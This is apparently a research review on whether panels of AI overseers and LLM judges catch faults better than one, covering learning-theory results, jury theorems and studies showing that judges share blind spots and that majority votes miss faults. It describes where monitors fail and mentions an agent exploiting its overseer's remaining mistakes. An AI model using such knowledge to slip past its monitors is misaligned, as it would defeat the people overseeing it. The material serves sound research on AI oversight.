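If she settles on p, then p stays incomplete forever, while q and the third scientist's guess of zeros are right. If she settles on q, the same happens with p and q swapped. If she keeps following the third scientist, new 1s keep appearing and making her wrong, while p and q are both right. Two of the three scientists succeed in every case, but she never does. Yet a program that ran p and q side by side and returned the first value from either would be right in every case. She can therefore give the right answer without knowing who is right, provided she may write her own.

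### Selection by labelled examples

In ordinary classification, it is easy to find out which member to trust because, as Charikar and colleagues note, additional labelled examples show which candidate is the most accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 4,700 independent labelled cases are enough to pick with 95% confidence, from nine overseers, one whose error rate is within five percentage points of the best. For 900 overseers, about 8,400 are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the panel's size.

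If the new examples are all positive, this test cannot expose an overseer that is too lenient, because an overseer that passes everything gets a perfect score on any collection of approved actions. Such examples can only expose an overseer that is too strict. Even with labels, a good score on a sample does not protect developers against an agent that looks for its overseer's remaining mistakes.

### Two generators that cannot be combined

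The same difficulty can arise when a learner does not have to describe the target. In a model Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a generator sees positive data and must, from some point on, output only new members of the target. This is much easier than identification, since a single generator can succeed on any class whose languages one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

*On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* proves that two classes can each have a generator that succeeds on it, even though no single generator succeeds on both. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) independently found a simpler proof in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Every target in their first class contains all the whole numbers from some point upward, and every target in their second contains all the negative integers. Targets in either class may also contain other integers. A generator for the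 first class can output larger and larger positive numbers, and a generator for the second can output −1, −2, −3 and so on, each skipping numbers it has already seen.

A hostile teacher defeats any generator that tries to handle both classes:

1. She shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator outputs a number larger than any she has shown. It must do so eventually, because the target might be exactly the whole numbers.
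2. She decides never to show that number. She shows −1, then continues upward from beyond the number she skipped.
3. The generator must again output a larger number, because the target might contain only the numbers shown so far and everything from here upward. She skips that number too, shows −2 and continues in the same way.

In the end she has shown every negative integer, so the target belongs to the second class. But the generator has output infinitely many numbers that are not in the target.

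The generator could succeed if it were allowed to ask whether particular numbers belong to the target. It could output negative numbers while asking about −1, −2, −3 and so on, then switch permanently to large positive numbers after the first "no". Bai and colleagues prove that one question per step is enough to combine even an infinite sequence of generators, provided that the time each generator takes to become always right depends only on the target, not on the order of the data. With such questions, a single learner can also identify any countable class of languages.

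A fixed number of questions, however large, adds nothing. A generator can assume that the answer to each question is "no" until the number it is about appears in the data. After finitely many steps, all its assumed answers are right.

For overseers, the failure to combine generators matters less than the failure to combine learners. The generator failure requires at least one uncountable class, but the set of all standards that a program could list is countable. In the missing-integers example, a single learner fails even though the class is countable.

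### Attempts to select the right model

Kohli found that at least one of nine judges was right on 94.9% of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while the majority was right on 72.0%. Such gaps exaggerate how much accuracy could improve by choosing better among the judges' answers. If one judge gave every question the first of three possible labels, another the second and another the third, one of them would always be right, even if none had read the questions.

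*RE-PRESENT* (2026) trained a classifier to predict, from the models' responses to a question, which of them had answered correctly. On disputed questions, a group of smaller models reached 54.7% accuracy with this classifier and 54.9% by pooling the models' probabilities. Perfect selection would have reached 89.6%. A group of larger models gave almost the same result. The classifiers tended to favour models that were strong overall, and in each group the classifier chose the same model for more than half of the disputed questions.

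Labelled questions help more. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) used them to estimate each model's reliability by subject, then used those estimates to choose among the models' answers to new questions. In one group of models, this raised accuracy from 88.6% for the most common answer to 96.2%, closing 67.7% of the gap to perfect selection. In another, it raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.7%, closing 36.0% of the gap. But in both groups the method was only about one percentage point better than the single best model, so most of the gain came from identifying the strongest model rather than from telling which model was right about a particular question.

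A test that is better than chance can also do harm. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) used a verifier to choose among candidate plans for tasks that involve software tools. In 181 cases, the majority's choice was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. The verifier picked the correct plan in 90 of these cases, compared with 66 expected from random choice. But across all contested cases, it also overturned 175 correct majority decisions, because the majority was right in many more cases than the 181 the verifier could correct.

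Disagreement alone can prove that at least one member of a panel is at fault, but not which one. The method in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calculates which error rates are compatible with the judges' pattern of agreement and raises an alarm if none would meet a required standard. For example, if two judges grade 100 outputs as pass or fail and disagree on 20, they have made at least 20 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 90% accurate. The method doesn't need to know the correct answers and gives no false alarms. But it can never detect that judges who agree are wrong, as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges.

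### Giving one overseer the same test

These results suggest that a panel whose members cover different standards is useful mainly when developers have an independent way to test which member is right. But a single overseer could use the same test. If people can say whether any given action is permitted, one learner that asks them enough questions can identify any standard in a numbered class, so a panel is unnecessary in theory.

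When a test can check only specific proposals, as when engineers check every report of a suspected fault, a panel has a clearer advantage over an overseer that must give one answer. But a single model allowed to submit several reports could have the same advantage, so it comes from letting the engineers check several answers rather than from using several models.

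## What evidence the overseers receive

Several of the cases in which a panel beats a single overseer depend on the overseers seeing only approved examples. Giving overseers labelled mistakes changes the results. A recent theorem shows by how much for the task of deciding whether a model ever produces a wrong output, which is closer to everyday oversight than writing out a full criterion.

### Detecting that a model makes mistakes

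Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a detector that learns from true statements. An unknown language K contains all true statements, and a set G contains everything a language model can output. At each step, the detector receives another member of K, can check whether particular statements belong to G, and reports "error" or "no error". To succeed, for every K in a numbered list of candidate languages, every G and every order of examples, its reports must all be correct from some step on.

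For example, suppose K contains the multiples of some whole number, and the examples are the even numbers. A model that outputs multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that outputs multiples of 3 does. A detector can take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far and compare the model's outputs with the multiples of that number. The divisor settles on 2 by the time 2 appears among the examples, if not sooner. Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector can handle the class of such sets, but this appears to be a mistake.

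They prove that a detector exists for a class exactly when a single learner can identify the class from positive data. A detector built from such a learner runs it and, at step t, checks the first t entries in a fixed list of all statements. It reports "error" if any of them belongs to G but not to the learner's current guess. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector eventually finds a false output if there is one, and never flags a true one.

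The opposite direction, building a learner from a detector, is more surprising because a yes-or-no report seems to contain much less information than a description of everything true. For each language in the class, the learner runs the detector on an imaginary model that outputs exactly that language. It then guesses the first language in the numbering that contains all the examples so far and for which the detector reports "no error". A language that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A language that contains all the truths and some falsehoods never conflicts with the examples, but the detector eventually reports an error for it. Only finitely many languages come before K, so the guess settles on K.

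Detection becomes possible for every class when the examples include labelled mistakes. Suppose the examples eventually include every possible statement, each labelled true or false. The detector reports "no error" until a statement labelled false turns out to be in G, and "error" from then on. It doesn't need a list of candidate languages or the statements labelled true. It changes its report at most once. A report of "error" is always correct, but "no error" never becomes certain, because the next statement labelled false might be in G.

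Karbasi and colleagues put no limit on the detector's computing power, so the negative result applies to more capable detectors too. They leave open how many labelled mistakes a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. The simple rule above would never recover if someone labelled one of the model's true outputs as false.

### Two detectors that disagree forever

Karbasi and colleagues consider one detector at a time. What follows for panels is a deduction from their model, not one of their results.

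Suppose the truth contains either all the integers or all but one, and the model under review can output any integer. The model then makes errors exactly when an integer is missing from the truth. Of the two specialists for this class, one assumes that nothing is missing, and the other assumes that the first integer not yet seen is missing. As detectors, the first always reports "no error", and the second always reports "error" because the model can output the integer it assumes is missing. The two therefore always disagree, although one of them is right whatever the truth is.

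A combining rule that uses only the overseers' reports gets the same two reports in every case. A rule that also uses the positive data still fails, because the hostile teacher can defeat it the same way she defeats a single learner. She holds back one number until the rule announces an error, as it eventually must, then shows that number and holds back another. She eventually shows every integer, so the model makes no errors, but the rule announces an error infinitely often.

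A single labelled mistake is enough to settle the disagreement. The panel can follow the first detector until someone labels an integer as false, then follow the second from then on. If nothing is missing, no such label appears and the panel is always right. If 5 is missing, the panel is right once someone labels 5 as false. But one detector could follow the same rule, so two are unnecessary when such labels are available.

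The label may take a long time to arrive. If one in 10,000 outputs is wrong and people label a random sample, the first 1,000 have a 90% chance of containing no mistake. People would need to label about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The specialists can shorten the search because their criteria differ about only one integer at any moment. When people check that integer, they either find the mistake or make the second specialist move on to its next candidate.

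Yes-or-no reports, like verdicts on single outputs, make team success too easy, because if two detectors always give opposite answers, one of them is right on every question. Charikar and colleagues prove that no finite list of guesses is enough if any finite number of integers may be missing, but one of the two detectors is still right each time. The equivalence between detection and identification therefore fails for teams if different members may be right about different models. It holds if, for each truth, the same member must be right about every possible model, because one can then convert each member separately.

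If more than half of the detectors must be right about each model, a majority vote turns the panel into one successful detector, even on positive data, because the successful detectors eventually agree permanently.

### Which labels help

Labels help only if they concern the distinction that the overseers cannot yet make. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that generates mathematics with a perfect proof checker, which rejects every invalid statement but cannot distinguish valuable theorems from trivial ones. They wrote a short script that produced and verified an elaborate equation, involving the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, that amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

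Suppose a generator must learn to produce all the valuable statements it has not yet seen, and nothing else. If the candidate sets of valuable statements all lie within the same set of valid ones, the generator succeeds only if the candidates meet Angluin's tell-tale condition, with or without a validity checker. Labelled examples of valid but worthless statements would remove this limit. By analogy, a compiler identifies programs that do not run, but an overseer that has to recognise hidden back doors needs examples of working programs that contain them.

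Reviewers may find it easier to say that two outputs deserve different verdicts than to say which one is bad. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* covers learners that see only such pairs. If exactly one integer is missing from the target, every correct pair contains it, so the pairs {5, 8} and {5, 12} show that 5 is missing. Even if finitely many pairs are mistaken, a learner can find the missing integer by counting how many pairs omit each integer.

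Positive data are much less robust to errors for this class. If one example may be a mistake, the teacher can list all the integers, and any of them could be the one that does not belong. No single learner or finite panel can then succeed, because finitely many learners can settle on only finitely many answers to the same list. An archive with one wrongly approved action could put overseers in this position.

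For other classes, pairs are worse than positive examples. If a standard permits either all actions of type A or all actions of type B, a single approved action shows which type it permits, but no number of pairs with one action of each type can show this.

### Learning from split data

Kohli found that judges that see the same input often make the same mistakes, so developers might try giving each overseer different evidence. Jain and colleagues model this with split teams, whose members can pool what they have seen only finitely many times. Every number in the target appears in at least one learner's stream of examples, but the teacher decides which learners see it. Any learner can call for an exchange, which gives all of them every example that any of them has seen so far. If they could do this after every example, they would be an ordinary team.

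For every team of two or more, splitting the data makes some classes unlearnable. Consider again the AI agent that may spend either without limit or up to some limit in whole dollars. Two overseers that see all approved purchases can cover both cases. If each sees only some of the purchases, no panel of any size can, because the teacher can proceed as follows:

1. Show purchases of an agent without a limit until the overseers reach a point after which nobody will call for another exchange and at least one overseer, A, will keep its guess, whatever purchases come next. There must be such a point, or the teacher could provoke exchanges and changes of guess forever.
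2. From then on, show new purchases only to A.
3. A's guess no longer changes, and the other overseers' guesses cannot depend on purchases they never see. The panel therefore ends up with the same guesses whether the limit is 1,000 dollars, 2,000 dollars or any other amount that allows the purchases already shown. It has finitely many guesses for infinitely many possible limits.

Split teams fail in the same way on the class with at most one missing integer, and unlimited computing power would not help. Jain and colleagues show that, without limits on computation, a split team of any size can learn exactly the classes in which every language has a tell-tale. One learner that sees all the data can learn those too. So when a panel's members see different examples and can pool them only finitely often, the panel loses the advantage it gains from missing information on positive data.

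The advantage that teams gain from limits on computation can remain when the data is split among their members. Some teams of three, of which two must succeed, can still learn classes that no single learner can, even if that learner sees all the data.

Adding streams can make matters even worse. Jain and colleagues prove this with languages defined using blocks of consecutive numbers, which for blocks of three are {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and so on. A language of the first kind contains at most one number from each block, and its smallest number is the number of a program that lists it. A language of the second kind contains at least one complete block, and the position of the first complete block, counting from zero, is the number of a program that lists the language.

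With two learners, at least one of them must see two numbers from any complete block. It can then call for an exchange, and both can learn the language. With three learners, the teacher can give each of them one number from every complete block, so nobody's own stream rules out the first kind. No team of three or more can guarantee even one success. A fraud that consists of three transfers, each innocent in itself, would pose a similar problem for three overseers that each see one transfer. (The theorem relies on languages that encode their own programs. Extra streams do no such harm if an algorithm can decide which numbers belong to each language in the class.)

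If more than two thirds of a split team must succeed, the team can be rebuilt so that every member succeeds. Each new member outputs the majority vote of the m original members that, as of the last exchange, had gone longest without changing their guess. The single learner that replaces a team on positive data uses a similar vote. If one of these m members changes its guess, the new member that runs it requests another exchange. The exchanges eventually stop, and even a member that saw almost none of the evidence ends up with a correct program.

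Jain and colleagues also show that some learners need to share very little. One kind of learner remembers only its current guess and updates it after each new example. A split team can learn any class that such a learner can identify, and every member succeeds. The members all hold the same guess and call for an exchange only when a new example would change it.

### Independent errors and better-informed members

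Overseers with different evidence may make less similar mistakes, but each knows less. Suppose an overseer with all the evidence is right in 80% of cases, and one with partial evidence in 70%. Even if the partially informed overseers err completely independently, a majority vote of three is right in only 78.4% of cases, while a majority vote of five is right in 83.7%.

Extra votes make a panel less accurate if each member's partial evidence is misleading. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of models on 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to North Hill, West City or East Town. All four know of a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is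 about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. North Hill, which can also be reached by road, is the right choice, but the agents can tell only by combining their clues.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so in 80.7%. The tasks exaggerate how often partial evidence misleads, because the researchers kept only generated tasks that a model could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. But the agents failed to bring out the decisive facts even though they could talk to each other. When the researchers made every agent share all its information at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

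This remedy suits a fixed body of evidence, because one complete exchange gives every overseer the same information. The theorems about split data concern evidence that keeps arriving after the last exchange, as when several monitors watch an agent continuously.

A less drastic rule also worked. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two such rounds and a final summary, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 80.0%. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) let a controller decide who speaks next. It calls on the agent that has spoken least when the aim is to obtain new evidence, and on the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's when the aim is to challenge or clarify a view. Groups with this controller were more accurate than groups that spoke in fixed turns, and sometimes more accurate than groups in which every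 agent had all the evidence. How a panel discusses its evidence can matter, as well as how much evidence each member has.

Better evidence can help even if every judge receives the same evidence. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims in which the researchers had altered a number. Of 214 false claims that a stronger model could recognise as false, all three judges accepted 15.9% when they saw only the claim, and none when they also saw a trusted source. For 190 false scientific claims, adding sources reduced unanimous acceptances from ten to none. Without sources, a panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 of the 190, more than the small models did.

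The gains depend on the quality of the source and the type of error. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted sources with the top result of a simple keyword search, the majority accepted only 1.6% of false scientific claims, down from 21.1% without sources, but also only 29.5% of true ones, down from 59.5%. For claims that contradicted themselves, trusted sources raised the majority's acceptance of false claims from 1.3% to 13.8% and of true claims from about 55% to 100%.

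Judges may also ignore the evidence they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that models grading answers often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The conflicts were artificial, since the researchers created them by swapping the reference answers. Still, developers who give each judge different documents cannot assume that the verdicts will reflect those documents.

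In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct without running them. When the models split four to three, Shu replaced one majority vote with a different kind of evidence, the result of a partial test run. This raised the panel's accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%, still below the 87.60% accuracy of the test run alone.

The tests in the partial run came from the full suite that defined correctness, so a program that failed any of them was certainly faulty. But under a rule that replaces only one vote, five judges who approve the program still outvote the failed test.

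## Whether the members fail on the same cases

The team theorems do not cover how often a panel's members make mistakes on the same cases. Finding out whether voting makes the panel more dependable therefore requires voting theory and measurement.

### Condorcet's theorem and effective votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three such voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With nine voters the figure is 98.0%, and it approaches 100% as more join. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right in 35.2% of cases, and adding voters lowers that figure.

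Without independence, the accuracy of individual voters says little about the majority. Suppose that each of three voters errs on 20 cases out of 100:

| How the errors overlap | Cases the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two voters err on the same case | 100 |
| The voters err independently | 89.6 on average |
| All three err on the same 20 cases | 80 |
| Exactly two voters share every error | 70 |

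A common way to summarise the overlap is the effective number of votes. If k judges have errors with a mean correlation of r, they count as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

votes. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For judges with equal error rates, the average of k correlated errors varies as much as the average of that many independent ones. If r is 0, the judges count as k votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. For any positive r, the number never exceeds 1/r, however many judges join. At r = 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 votes.

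The effective number depends only on how errors overlap in pairs, so it does not determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose each of three judges errs on 20% of cases and each pair errs together on 4%, as independent judges would. Their effective number is three, but their majority is right on 88% of cases if the three never all err on the same case, and on 96% if the third judge errs whenever the other two do.

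### Nine judges and thirty-two judges

Kohli measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In two of his datasets, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

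On the first dataset, the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the majority did worse than the best judge.

Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by working out how often each judge confuses one label with another at three levels of difficulty, then simulating independent votes at those rates. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of the items in the first dataset, 22 percentage points more than the real majority. On the other two datasets, the simulated majority did better by 14.0 and 7.6 points.

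All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. No voting rule could have corrected those 29 verdicts, and nobody looking for disagreement would have noticed them. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy, estimated from the correct answers, gave 72.2%. Using judges from different developers helped little, since their mean correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same developer. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude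 Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

The choice of items may exaggerate the problem, because people disagree about many of them and a "mistake" that nine models share may be a defensible reading. Ten randomly drawn human labels per item count as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula, because people also depart from the majority more often when an item is ambiguous. But ambiguity does not fully explain the result, since the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On 1,000 questions from RewardBench, a test with fixed answers about which of two replies is better, they counted as 1.99.

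The models in Kohli's panel date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved reviewing code or watching an agent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On items from the same three sources, the 32 judges counted as 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes. The formula then gives mean correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's panel. The larger panel also has more models per developer, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the increase. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, counted as 1.68 votes.

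These counts treat every departure from the most common human label as an error, even where people disagree. Li and colleagues therefore also asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the split of human opinion as accurately as the panel does. The 32 judges were as accurate as between 2.3 and 3.8 people on the language tasks and 1.5 people on toxicity. Li and colleagues extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most 4.0 people on the language tasks.

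### The majority and the best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover them. The 98.4% figure does not show that the models know the answers, because each question has four options and 15 models guessing at random would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

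The majority's score is almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%, and better than 11 of the 15 models. But the majority of 15 independent voters, each right on 75% of questions, would have been right on about 98%. The models fell short because they made the same mistakes. On average, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of these shared errors came from missing evidence. Several of the hardest questions concern documents that the models had not been given, and another concerns a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Adding more models that lack the same evidence would not correct these errors.

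*LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict people's preferences between chatbot responses that contain advertising. There too, a majority vote of eight judges roughly tied with the best judge, and a small model trained on human preferences did significantly better than the vote.

| Panel and task | Best member | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, first language dataset (Kohli) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
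| Nine judges, second language dataset | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Nine judges, choosing explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Nine judges, choosing the better reply | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Eight judges, labelled advertising (*LLMAdBench*) | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Eight judges, unlabelled advertising | 50.3% | 50.4% |

A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members err independently. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. The two weaker judges overrule the strong judge's right answers more often than they correct its wrong ones.

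Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30 on three sets of questions. In every group, the best member missed some question that another member got right. But the majority was more accurate than the best member in only 9.95% of groups on general knowledge, 4.68% on common misconceptions and 0.61% on reasoning across several documents. On average, the weaker members overruled a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

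This comparison favours the best member, because Kim identified it by its score on the same questions. When he chose it using half of the questions and tested it on the rest, the majority vote beat it in 16.15%, 12.81% and 3.42% of groups. So even developers who must pick their best judge using a limited set of labelled cases would usually do better with that judge than with a vote of three models from such pools.

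### Similar mistakes across developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

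Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Similar mistakes also bias a judge in favour of the models it reviews. When Kim and colleagues marked models against another model's answers, this overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

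*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers. The researchers measured similarity as how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

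Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If this continues, future panels could be more accurate than today's but have less independent votes. The trend is a correlation among models released by early 2025, and Goel and colleagues did not establish its cause.

Agreement among judges can therefore be a poor guide to whether they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that scored work against written criteria on seven sets of items. On five or six of the seven, depending on the setting, even the pair of judges that agreed least agreed with each other more than the best judge agreed with the reference labels.

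For an alarm that any member can raise, what matters is how often every member misses the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this rate exactly for two overseers. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

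If two overseers each accept 20% of false claims and err independently, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% get past both, so a claim that fools one overseer has a 49% chance of fooling the other. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share that gets past both to 8.2%. Lowering each overseer's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.8%.

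Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They read each model's verdict either from its answer or with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes let through fewer false claims than the models' answers did, 9.1% against 13.3%, after the researchers adjusted for how readily each said "true". Almost all of this gain came from higher accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

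Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, two overseers each judge the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, the claim that it is larger. If both overseers accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. This test works even when the overseers agree, unlike the alarms described earlier, which depend on judges disagreeing with each other. But if both overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the mistake because their answers are consistent. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were.

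### Panels that beat a strong baseline

Studies that favour panels often compare them with something other than the best member. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared the panels they proposed in 2024 with the average judge. Their finding is compatible with his own results, since the majority vote in the Colombian law benchmark was also far better than the average model but still worse than the best.

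The strongest recent evidence for panels comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). One model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. That model and three from other developers then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates. Liu selected the candidate whose answer matched the most common answer among these four solutions. The main baseline was the most common answer among the 12 candidates.

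The panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and from 36.7% to 56.7% on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. It also matched or beat four models trained specifically to check solutions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for instance, the panel scored 96.6% and the best of these models scored 95.6%.

The panel succeeded even though its errors were not unusually independent. Their mean correlation was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel but lower than the 0.68 that Liu measured when one model answered repeatedly. Two features of the task helped. The members solved the problems themselves instead of judging someone else's work, and a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so if two of four members are right and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer still wins.

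Liu's formula shows how this scattering reduces unanimous errors. If s is the probability that a mistaken member gives the most popular wrong answer, then M members who are all mistaken agree on that answer with probability sᴹ. With four members and s = 0.5, they agree on it in one of every 16 joint errors, on average. A pass-or-fail verdict allows only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and every joint error is unanimous. We can infer that the advantage Liu found will be smaller for overseers that give yes-or-no verdicts.

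The results by subject fit this explanation. On the set of 500 mathematics problems, the panel was unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of its unanimous answers were right. On graduate-level science questions with a few answer choices, only 76.9% of its unanimous answers were right. Some of the shared errors there came from a convention that every model followed, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

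Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal, but points out that developers rarely know in advance which member is strongest. Kim's test on held-out questions partly answers this, since a labelled sample was usually enough to find a member that did better than the vote. Without labelled cases, a vote at least keeps developers from accidentally relying on one of the weaker members.

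Combining judges can also help when a method weights them instead of counting votes equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes one such system, Weaver, and attributes its effectiveness partly to low correlation between the verifiers' scores. But a learned combination can also do worse than its best member. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), combining three verifiers from the same family gained 1.23 points over the best single verifier, but a trained model that combined nine verifiers scored 52.26%, while the best of them scored 59.26% alone. The weaker verifiers diluted the strongest one's signal, and there was too little training data to learn a stable combination.

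Li and colleagues found that the most accurate judges did not form the most accurate panel on any of four datasets, whether the panel had five members or seven. They scored every possible panel of those sizes from their pools of 32 judges, over 3.5 million panels per dataset. Replacing at most two of the most accurate judges raised the majority's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the replacements ranked 11th or lower on their own. The judges they replaced were strong but largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains on new cases would probably be smaller.

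## Choosing the members and the voting rule

After choosing a panel's members, a developer must decide what happens when they disagree. The panel can follow the majority, raise an alarm whenever any member does, or use a selector, which is a person or program that decides which member to believe in each case. The best choice depends largely on whether the members catch the same faults or different ones.

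### Three specialists under three rules

Suppose programs written by an AI can contain three kinds of fault: security holes, calculation errors and leaks of private data. A panel has one specialist for each kind. Each specialist catches 90% of the faults in its specialty and 5% of other faults, and flags 2% of sound programs. Assume the specialists err independently and that no program has more than one fault.

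If a program has a security hole, all three specialists miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9%, so an alarm that any member can trigger catches about 91% of security holes. A majority rule requires two flags and catches 8.8%. The security specialist and exactly one colleague flag the program with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 8.55%, and the other possible majorities account for the rest. The table applies these rates to 10,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty, with the three kinds of fault equally common.

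| Rule | Faults caught | Sound programs flagged | Caught, out of 100 faults | False alarms, out of 9,900 sound programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8.8% | 0.12% | 9 | 12 |
| Any member | 91.0% | 5.9% | 91 | 582 |
| Selector that always consults the right specialist | 90.0% | 2.0% | 90 | 198 |
| One specialist alone | 33.3% | 2.0% | 33 | 198 |

A majority vote catches far fewer faults than a single specialist does, because two of the three members rarely catch any given fault and a majority needs at least one of them. Whether or not the members' errors are independent, a majority vote can catch at most 10% of the faults, while an alarm that any one member can trigger catches at least 90%.

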